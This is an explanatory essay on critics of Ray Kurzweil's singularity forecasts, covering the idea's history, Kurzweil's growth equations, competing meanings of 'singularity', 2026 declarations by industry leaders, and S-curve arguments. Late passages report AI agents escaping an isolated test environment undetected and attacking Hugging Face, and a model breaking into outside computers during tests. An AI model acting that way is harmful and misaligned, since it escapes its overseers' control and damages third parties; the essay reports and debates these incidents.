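# The critics of Kurzweil's singularity forecasts and the questions they would ask instead

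## Kurzweil's forecast and the charge that it answers the wrong question

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast or too strange for humans to follow. Its best-known forecaster is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who did early work on text and speech recognition and later became a principal researcher at Google. He expects human-level AI, which could do about everything a human mind can, by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Much of the public argument about the future of AI has been about whether those dates are roughly right. Some critics think this argument is misplaced because asking when the singularity will happen already assumes most of what needs proving.

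### The idea before Kurzweil

The idea of a singularity is older than the term. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended it to human thought. As the political scientists Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams expected the curve of progress to approach infinity by 2025 at the latest.

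In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) starts his history of the idea half a century after Adams, with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever-faster progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark included neither thinking machines nor a date. The British statistician I. J. Good added the machines in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent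 machine in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, joined the two ideas under the name "technological singularity", first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium. In 1983 he was more sure of the outcome than of how it would come about. By 1993 he had three mechanisms: steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and rivalry among people who each want the superior machine first. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), had projected the growth of computing power until it matched the needs of a human-level mind, and got a date before 2010. In 1998 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040.

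As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil noticed that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, and seldom because the engineers cannot make them work. He began to chart technologies to predict what would be feasible by the time a product was ready, and did this for business reasons long before he made forecasts about the human species. He drew on these charts for *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990); *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which contains his forecast for 2029; *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which gives the date 2045; and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which repeats both. In 2010 he scored his own predictions at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

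### From cheap computation to 2045

Kurzweil's forecast is a chain of steps that all depend on the price of computation. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage helps to build the next, as when engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. In 2005 he estimated that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would multiply it by about a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty.

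Kurzweil then compares computers with the human brain. His *A singularity q + a* (2005) estimates that matching the function of a whole brain takes about 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) calculations per second, but acknowledges that other estimates are up to a hundred times lower. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020.

A fast computer still needs a program, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected brain research to supply it. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of all the regions by the mid-2020s. In Big Think's interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said scientists would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. Programmers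 would then use the brain's methods without needing to copy any particular person's brain.

Kurzweil bases the first of his two dates, 2029, on hardware and software together. It is when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed that judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil asks for a "valid" test, one that demands a human command of language and common sense, and he has a bet with Mitch Kapor on the outcome, under rules he describes as much harder than other versions. He also expects the machine that passes to be well beyond the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this, since instantly answering every mathematical problem would give it away. "Human-level" is therefore a slightly misleading label for his 2029 prediction, because the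 machine he describes would match people in the last areas where they still lead and surpass them in nearly all others.

After that, Good expected the machines to leave human intelligence far behind, whereas Kurzweil expects people to join them. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he credits with abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The biological part of the mind will stay the same size while the artificial part keeps growing exponentially, so before long the artificial part will do most of the thinking. Meanwhile, machines that can read and rewrite their own design will improve themselves in ever shorter cycles.

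Kurzweil has described the second date, 2045, in more than one way. The 2005 book defines the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In the questions and answers from the same year, he calls the merger of people and machines "just the precursor" and says the singularity proper comes when people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. He said there that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He later spoke, in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, of humans multiplying their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, the expansion of the mind through that merger is itself the singularity, and people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

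Kurzweil's figure fell from a billion in 2005 to many millions in 2024, but the two figures measure different things. The first compares the machine intelligence produced in one year with the intelligence of all humanity, while the second compares an enhanced mind with the same mind unenhanced. If every living person were enhanced, the total would be many millions of times today's human intelligence, so the promise looks smaller even after this generous conversion. Neither version involves infinity. Kurzweil says explicitly that exponential growth stays finite and that he borrows the word "singularity" from physics as a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to comprehend. *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, called the concept "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

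*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date of 2045. It begins with a thousand dollars buying 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and with spending on computation that already exceeded 10¹¹ dollars a year when Kurzweil wrote. A year's purchases would then provide 10²⁵ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each make 10²⁶, so a tenfold rise in spending would bring the machines level with humanity. A further billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, which at one a year would last into the 2060s. They fit into the dozen or so years before 2045 only if the growth rate itself climbs steeply, as Kurzweil claims it does for information technology, or if spending rises enormously.

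Even if Kurzweil's arithmetic is right, AI Impacts sees no reason why the great disruption should wait until machine intelligence is a billion times humanity's. Machines matching all of humanity in the early 2030s ought to be disruptive enough. The billionfold level might serve as an upper bound, by which something drastic should surely have happened, but it wouldn't establish when the disruption will happen.

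The intermediate steps in Kurzweil's forecast have slipped, although he declares in the 2024 book that the world has "kept on schedule" and has not changed the two end dates. He now has computing per dollar doubling about every sixteen months, and he calculates that a dollar buys some 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005; doubling every year would have given a gain in the hundreds of thousands. In the 2005 book he wrote that nanotechnology, which was to supply robots the size of blood cells to work inside the brain, would reach maturity in the 2020s; in the 2024 book it is still "maturing" in the 2030s. He also now credits deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, with re-creating the powers of the neocortex.

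That could mean that the dates never depended much on the steps, or that the forecast had room for error. In support of his date, Kurzweil reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had long expected the milestone he set for 2029 to come in the 2040s or 2050s, but that by May 2022 their consensus had moved to 2029.

### What "when?" takes for granted

Anyone who predicts a year for the singularity makes at least four assumptions, and critics dispute each of them. The first is that the word names one event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who takes superhuman machines very seriously, argued in 2007 that the current definitions contradict one another. The second is that progress follows a law that leads to the singularity. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose lists of historical milestones supplied Kurzweil with data, sees only S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level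 off. The third is that there is some route from computing power to mind, and the neuroscientist David Linden complains that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it. The fourth is that machines will improve themselves explosively. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain researcher, denies this because they would run into limits on how big and fast computers can get.

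Kurzweil's forecast also assumes that the singularity will change society quickly, but the economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI over ten years than most of his colleagues do. It assumes that a forecaster can date the singularity decades ahead, which Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, doubts. Finally, it assumes that the singularity is coming whatever anybody decides. Fisher and Severini object that belief in an unstoppable transformation itself pushes people to race for it.

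This list of assumptions is serious, but it counts much more against the 2045 forecast than the 2029 one. A person can ask when a machine will pass the test in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor without believing in a law of history, an explosion or a merger, and the bet has rules by which Kurzweil can lose. The 2045 forecast depends on every assumption in the list, and nobody has written comparable rules for it. Asking "when?" is also useful. Kurzweil's first reason for asking it, that a good plan at the wrong time fails, applies equally to a government or a worker who has to prepare for capable machines. The critics have to show that the question rests on faulty assumptions and that another question would serve those people better.

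### Doubting the date and doubting the idea

Kurzweil's critics are most deeply divided over whether anyone should be forecasting this far ahead. Fisher and Severini use the term "weak sceptics" for those who share Kurzweil's interest in predicting technology over the long run but dispute his rate of growth or his model. Their chief example is Modis, who disagrees with Kurzweil about which curve fits the data. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the S-curves will take to flatten. Weak sceptics' own forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at around 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had offered his figure as a notional one, which makes the error less serious, though it is still an error.

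"Strong sceptics" hold that nobody can make meaningful predictions about technology so far ahead, or that such predictions deserve less attention than nearer-term ones. Boden is one, and so in practice is Acemoglu, who deliberately stopped his estimate of AI's economic effects at ten years. Fisher and Severini also count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn among the oldest strong sceptics, but that stretches the term. Unlike Boden's complaint about what forecasters can know, Searle's argument is about what machines can be, so it would hold even if forecasting were easy.

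Critics also differ in whether they doubt Kurzweil's date or the idea itself. Linden accepts that people will one day fully understand the brain, but not on Kurzweil's timetable. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments from trends and turned to surveys of experts instead, but still concluded that human-level machines were likely by the middle of the century. Both men doubt Kurzweil's way of getting a date, but neither disputes that such machines are possible. Hawkins disputes the idea itself. He argues that a self-improving computer would reach the same limits as any other, only a little sooner.

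The same news therefore counts against some critics more than others. If a machine won Kurzweil his bet with Kapor in 2028, everyone who had said 2060 would have been wrong. Hawkins's point about limits would be unaffected, and Boden could fairly reply that one correct prediction does not validate a method. If 2045 passed without a singularity, Kurzweil's date would be wrong, but a believer in Good's intelligence explosion could still expect one, because Good's idea never depended on that year.

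## Whether the word "singularity" names one event

People now use "singularity" for different ideas. Kurzweil means accelerating change along a smooth exponential curve, while Good described an intelligence explosion, so Kurzweil's date could prove wrong without refuting Good's idea. Vinge used the word for a horizon past which people cannot predict events because minds greater than theirs are driving them.

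The word's origin does not help anyone choose among its meanings. *Machines of Loving Grace* derives it from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, derives it from physics. Density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at the centre of a black hole, which is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary that nobody outside can see past because light cannot escape from behind it. Kurzweil also took the word from physics, but the black hole suits Vinge much better, because Kurzweil has published a good deal about what comes after the singularity.

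### Where the meanings conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the conflict in an essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). For each meaning he gave a modest core claim and a strong claim. The three core claims are compatible. The first is that change is faster today than it was five hundred years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. The second is that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than new gadgets alone could. The third is that, since intelligence is the source of technology, a technology that improves intelligence feeds back on itself.

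The strong claims are harder to combine. In Kurzweil's school, technology follows smooth curves so reliably that a forecaster can say when machines will pass a given threshold. In Vinge's, a person would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, so forecasters can say nothing about the time after such minds appear. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anybody who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. In Good's school, each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it hits physical limits.

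Kurzweil's timetable conflicts with the other two schools. He expects machines to match people by 2029 and then extends the same curve for another sixteen years. If the strong horizon claim is true, he cannot know anything about those years. The curve would instead bend sharply upwards soon after 2029 if the strong explosion claim is true, and machines would do what he expects of them before 2045. The two schools also contradict each other, because the explosion school predicts a rapid rise to physical limits and the horizon school holds that such predictions are impossible.

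Kurzweil could point out that he already counts self-improving machines among the causes of his curve, and that he says only people without enhancements will lose track of events. The strong horizon claim is also doubtful. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely bet that Deep Blue will win, and a person might similarly foresee the broad result of superhuman intelligence without foreseeing the steps. Yudkowsky's contradiction therefore applies only to people who make the strong claims. A writer can avoid it by making only the core claims, but those contain no dates.

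Asking when the singularity began also means something different in each school. Accelerating change has no clear beginning, because something that grows by a constant percentage behaves the same way throughout its history. A horizon depends on who is looking and how far ahead, so an economist and a chip designer could put it in different years and both be right. Only an explosion has an onset that somebody could in principle find on a chart, the point where machines start to improve machines faster than people did.

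### Nine meanings, or one

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010). They include a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and progress at an infinite rate, which he thought hardly anyone found plausible. Another is the midpoint of an S-curve, when change stops speeding up and starts to slow. This is close to what Modis expects and roughly the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast.

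Sandberg also compared mathematical models of the singularity, from rough sketches to economists' growth equations. He found that even slightly increasing returns, where doubling the inputs slightly more than doubles the output, tend to produce radical growth. Extremely rapid growth also becomes likely if people can copy minds like software, because a copied worker needs no upbringing or schooling. These results are much more useful for identifying which conditions to watch for than for predicting when those conditions will arise.

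Eden wanted to bring the meanings back together. His report describes the work of the Sapience Project, a London think tank that had studied the singularity since 2009. Eden and his colleagues had found many valid arguments against the idea but could not tell exactly what the critics were attacking. Writers disagreed over whether the singularity was an event or a period, whether there had been others, and whether the superior minds would be machines or altered people. The group held conference sessions in 2009 and 2010. It then invited experts with opposing views to write for a 2013 volume in which a known critic answers each essay.

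Eden concluded that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This formula helps locate disagreements. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts that evolution has been accelerating, from galaxies to aeroplanes, and that superintelligence is the next step. He denies only the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale this step would matter no more than earlier ones. But Eden allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a break that takes decades is hard to tell apart from ordinary fast change. The formula covers both Kurzweil's smooth curve and Good's sudden jump only because it allows such a wide range.

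Eden divides the idea again. In one scenario, which writers often describe as a danger, the superintelligence is a machine. In the other, which they usually describe as a utopia, it is a human whose mind technology has amplified, as Kurzweil expects. Eden thinks confusion between the two did much to spoil the debate over whether the subject deserved study. In that bitter debate, an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", some academic critics regarded the singularity as a religious idea, and others mocked it as the "rapture of the nerds".

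Eden replied that many critics were attacking the robot uprisings of Hollywood films, whereas serious writers worried about machines that are indifferent to people. He added that nobody at the conference sessions in Barcelona had argued for ignoring the risks of AI. That is weak evidence, since people who think a subject worthless seldom attend conferences about it. His view that the subject is legitimate has since gained support, and in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) hosted a lecture on the singularity. It is less clear that the word "singularity" names a single event.

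The Stanford statistician David Donoho uses the word differently, for a change in how researchers work. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) agrees that something fundamental had changed, but he calls "AI Singularity" the wrong narrative for the rapid progress of the previous ten years. Researchers in some fields now share their data and code that anyone can rerun, and they compete on public problems with a leaderboard. Where all three practices are standard, a scientist can rerun and modify another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, so good ideas spread and improve quickly. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and says that a discipline that adopts the practices "crosses this singularity". Machine learning has gone furthest, and he thinks outsiders who see its steady flow of advances wrongly suspect a mysterious power inside AI.

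Donoho maintains that if deep learning had never taken off, other methods could have produced many of the same gains. That can't be tested, but his account suggests that progress should be fastest where researchers share the most. The strongest AI systems of 2026 come from companies that keep their best models and much of their code private. That counts against sharing as the main explanation of recent progress, though it may still be a good explanation of progress in the 2010s. Donoho also writes that Kurzweil predicted the singularity for around 2030, which is closer to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, a small mistake that is easy to make because "singularity" is used so loosely.

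### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology company leaders went from predicting the singularity to announcing it. Their statements are a good test of the definitions, because it should be easier to check whether something has happened than whether it will.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Musk as saying as early as January that "we have entered the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X, in response to a post about recent advances in AI. He did not define the term in either statement. According to *מאסק ואלטמן*, an Israeli news report from Srugim, he added that AI is already superhuman in many fields. If that is his reason, he means something like the arrival of superintelligence. But he has not said how many fields are enough, and Deep Blue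 was superhuman in one field in 1997, so the claim is too vague to be proved false.

In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the current progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. Hassabis thus places the singularity in the future, so he and Musk disagree unless they mean different things by the word. His metaphor assumes that the singularity will happen but doesn't specify which kind he means. Only a long stall in AI progress would count against his claim, and he gave no date by which the singularity should arrive.

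Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has drawn on all three main meanings. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in a podcast interview in late July. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. That is Kurzweil's meaning. A year earlier, he had written in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon", which is Vinge's image, and that "the takeoff has started". "Takeoff" is the usual term for the start of Good's explosion.

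Altman's other statements rule out two of these meanings. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted in the essay that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He made these predictions while claiming that we are past the event horizon, so he was not using the term in Vinge's strong sense. He was not announcing Good's explosion either, because he described a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and said it was different from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

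That leaves accelerating change, which would be false if the curve flattened. Altman's dated predictions can also be checked, and the one for 2026 has held up well. In July, for example, one of Anthropic's models helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. The "gentle" singularity as a whole is harder to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat every new capability as another sign that it has arrived. Altman can therefore cite any number of confirmations without saying what would prove him wrong.

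In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" and that they had been operating on that basis since. In the letter, which Kahn quotes, they concede that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They seem to mean accelerating change in business, and Stripe has seen a jump in new customers since January. If those numbers fell back to their old trend, the Collisons would lose their evidence. No theory of the singularity explains why it would begin on New Year's Day, so the date is best read as part of a working assumption.

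Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful declaration. "The singularity is here," he said in a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October (text in Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He defines the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that humans struggle to keep up. He cites AI systems' proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses and drug candidates that researchers have designed or identified with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. He also says that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

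Clark quotes Vinge in support, but like Altman he is talking about acceleration. The passage he quotes begins with "greater-than-human intelligence" driving progress. Clark's definition is weaker because it leaves out this condition, so human scientists with much better tools could bring about the singularity he describes. Clark also called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and then told an audience of economists and bankers what to expect, which he could not do if Vinge's strong claim were true.

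Unlike Altman, Clark provides a way to test the claim. He says that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century, with ever more researchers while new ideas seem to get harder to find, and he expects AI to speed up science as a whole "in the coming years". If output per researcher is still falling some years from now, he will have been wrong. His evidence is a set of impressive examples and a quantity of code, which do not yet show a reversal because neither measures the progress of science in general. The announcement that the singularity is here is therefore largely a forecast, and Clark sets no deadline for it.

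The declarations also put the singularity at different times. Altman placed humanity past the event horizon by June 2025, the Collisons chose 1 January 2026, and in May Hassabis still thought it was ahead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, treated it as separate from human-level AI. He said in March that such AI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

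### How the experts answered

Shivam reports what several researchers told Business Insider about Altman's remark. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not believe that AI had reached the threshold and doubted that Altman believed it either. Only a month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Both are right if the word has Good's meaning, because AI still depends on human researchers to improve it. But their objections do not apply if the word means accelerating change, because rapid progress is then what the singularity consists of.

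People and machines already share the work of building new AI systems, so observers will have to argue about how much of it the machines must do to count as recursive self-improvement. Shivam thinks recursive self-improvement at least gives people a threshold they can check, but that depends on a system either doing it or not doing it.

Bostrom doubted that anyone would notice the threshold. He compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and can never return, but everything looks the same as before. If he is right, the people living through a singularity might be unable to say when it began. He did point to an observable limit, however. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience once in use. In The Week's account, he likened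 them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Srugim reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, made a similar point about a model that broke into outside computers during tests. They noted that the model had learned nothing and was exactly the same afterwards. This fairly describes current systems, but it does not rule out Good's intelligence explosion. Good's machine only has to design a better successor, and it could do that without learning anything from the work.

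The economist Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get any purpose they display from the people who set their objectives. Brian Jackson, of the research firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Both require AI to have its own goals, a condition that none of the three main meanings includes. Good hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A machine with no wishes of its own could start the intelligence explosion he described if somebody told it to.

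James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the only person in Shivam's account of the answers who agreed with Altman. He cited a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrat said it showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". But he and Altman agree on little beyond the wording, since Altman expects the singularity to be "hugely positive" and Barrat is describing the disaster he has warned of.

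The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, denies that anyone has lost control. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that a human at OpenAI launched the test, that the usual safeguards were not in place, and that a physical firewall would have stopped the attack. He says people could still switch AI off, and that mainly greed keeps them from doing so. He is right that losing control of some programs for several days falls far short of losing control of technology. But he makes control sound easier than it was, because an operator cannot switch off an attack that nobody has noticed. The agents got out undetected, according to *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future.

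Marcus also complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the singularity, so he tries several definitions himself. He writes that people have not merged with computers, and he doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee. He calls the idea that AI has reached Good's level "laughable", citing ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. By his count, current AI can do at most two of them.

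This is the right approach, but Marcus applies it unevenly. He scores the ten tasks himself and offers little evidence about the horizon. He also cites employers who are rehiring staff, which isn't relevant to any of the three main meanings. Most importantly, he does not test plain acceleration, the meaning that best fits what Altman and Clark have claimed. Clark has since supplied a definition, so the complaint that nobody has one is out of date.

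### Which claim, and what would refute it

The critics' arguments suggest that it is better to ask what exactly a speaker is claiming, and what would show the claim to be false, than to ask whether the singularity has begun. Some people in the industry have come close to stating their concerns in this testable form. Shivam describes a July statement in which more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated AI research begins to compound faster than institutions can track. That condition still needs a numerical threshold, but officials could monitor the process it describes.

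A good reply to all this is that people can use a loose term to talk about something real. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but nobody concludes that it never happened. Kahn grants that the singularity may be a matter of interpretation but says the "extraordinary acceleration of change" is beyond debate. Some of the evidence for that acceleration is weaker than it looks. For example, the time between releases of Anthropic's leading models has shrunk from 444 days to about 60, but companies decide for themselves what counts as a new version. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, are harder to dismiss. METR measures the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI agent can complete at least half the time. Shivam reports that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026.

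So the critics should not treat the vagueness of the word as proof that nothing unusual is happening. But the reply does not make "when?" answerable, because forecasters cannot date a change that has no agreed beginning. Being told that the singularity has begun is also little help to anyone who has to act. A government that believed Clark might hurry to bring AI into its laboratories, whereas one that feared Good's explosion would want a way to slow AI research before machines began designing better machines.

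## Whether technological change follows a law of acceleration

If technological change followed a law of acceleration, a forecaster could leave the definition of "singularity" open and follow the curve until it passed whatever level mattered. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, call this the "Argument from Acceleration": technological progress has long been speeding up, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. Kurzweil offers both a history of the acceleration and a reason for it. Most of his critics accept that technology has sped up in recent centuries, but they dispute whether a law explains it and what curve it will follow next.

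### Kurzweil's derivation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expresses the feedback behind his law as equations for computing. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that computer power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power, because engineers use existing computers to design better ones, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which means that knowledge grows faster the more of it there is. The solution is the exponential W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. Computer power grows at the same percentage rate.

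In Kurzweil's data, computing speed per dollar grew faster than exponentially. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century machines on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To explain the curve, he added N, the amount people spend on computation, which he assumed was also growing exponentially. If knowledge (W) grows in proportion to the total computing in use, which is N times speed per dollar (V), then dW/dt = bNV, and the growth rate of knowledge itself rises exponentially.

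Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives growth whose percentage rate rises linearly, which is slower than he claimed. He corrected this error in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, where the solution is a "double exponential" of the form exp(ke^(gt)).

The corrected algebra is sound, but it assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because separate inventions can multiply one another's effects. He does not allow for the opposite possibility, that engineers make the easy discoveries first. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computer power, then with constant spending it would grow roughly as the square of time, far slower than any exponential. Growth would stay exponential only while spending on computation grew exponentially,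 and spending can't outgrow the economy for ever. So if new ideas are getting harder to find, as Clark told the IMF, Kurzweil's law depends on spending at least as much as on feedback.

Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential formula to his 49 machines, which can be compared with what happened next. By that formula, computing per dollar should have been doubling about every 14 months in 2005 and every 11 months by 2023, for a total gain of more than 200,000-fold. The gain he reported in 2024 was only about 11,200-fold, with a doubling every 16 months. That is still very fast exponential growth, but the doubling time has lengthened when by his law it should have shortened, so on his own figures the exponential growth rate has stopped rising.

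### Three curves that begin alike

A quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by about a tenth of itself per unit of time can follow different curves, depending on how its percentage growth rate changes. If the rate stays constant, the quantity follows the exponential curve X = e^(0.1t). If the rate falls in proportion to the room left below a ceiling of 1,000, it follows the logistic curve, or S-curve, X = 1,000/(1 + 999e^(−0.1t)). If the rate rises in proportion to the quantity's size, it follows the hyperbolic curve X = 10/(10 − t).

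| | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per unit of time | 0.1X | 0.1X(1 − X/1,000) | 0.1X² |
| Value at time 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value at time 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Value at time 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Value at time 30 | 20.1 | 19.7 | none (infinite at time 10) |
| Value at time 50 | 148 | 129 | none |
| Value at time 100 | 22,026 | 957 | none |

At time 30 the logistic curve is about 2 percent below the exponential. Few historical measurements are accurate enough to detect that gap, so a forecaster at that point could not tell from the data whether there was a ceiling. By time 100 the exponential is 23 times as high as the logistic curve. With a ceiling of 10,000, the gap at time 30 would have been about 0.2 percent, so early data are an even poorer guide to how high a ceiling is than to whether one exists.

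In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) suggests that most people would see the difference between an exponential and a logistic curve once the gap reached 15 percent, which happens when the logistic curve is at about 13 percent of its ceiling. In the example, that is around time 50, with almost eightfold growth still to come. His own curves for world population show how uncertain a ceiling can be. Fitting the years since 1900 gives a ceiling of about 9 billion people. Fitting the period since the time of Christ gives 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times as many, to be reached around the year 2700, with an error of up to 75 percent either way. He thinks the larger figure may not be absurd, because one S-curve can follow another.

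Kurzweil often writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage at which it starts to look explosive, and in 2005 he thought many technologies were close to theirs. An exponential curve has no such stage. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew the same curve four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line. Something that grows by 10 percent a year always looks explosive compared with its past.

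Neither an exponential nor Kurzweil's double exponential has a singularity, because both have a finite value at every date. Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a particular time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil shows that this happens whenever knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one. He doubts that this describes the real world, because matter and energy appear to be finite and infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. He prefers a weaker feedback, in which knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W log W, which gives the double exponential again. The two assumptions would be very hard to tell apart by measurement, but only the first implies a date at which the formula breaks down. Kurzweil chose 2045 because of the level he expects computing to have reached by then, not because the mathematics of his curve gives that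 date.

### Modis's S-curve for the universe

Modis believes that all natural growth is logistic, meaning that its rate depends on how much growth has already happened and how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly until they run short of grass, and a rumour spreads quickly until most people have heard it.

To measure change as a whole, Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones on a list are about equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. The industrial revolution, for example, came 123 years before the cluster of modern physics, cars and electricity, which came 50 years before the transistor and nuclear energy. By Modis's measure, the modern physics cluster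 brought roughly two and a half times as much change as the industrial revolution.

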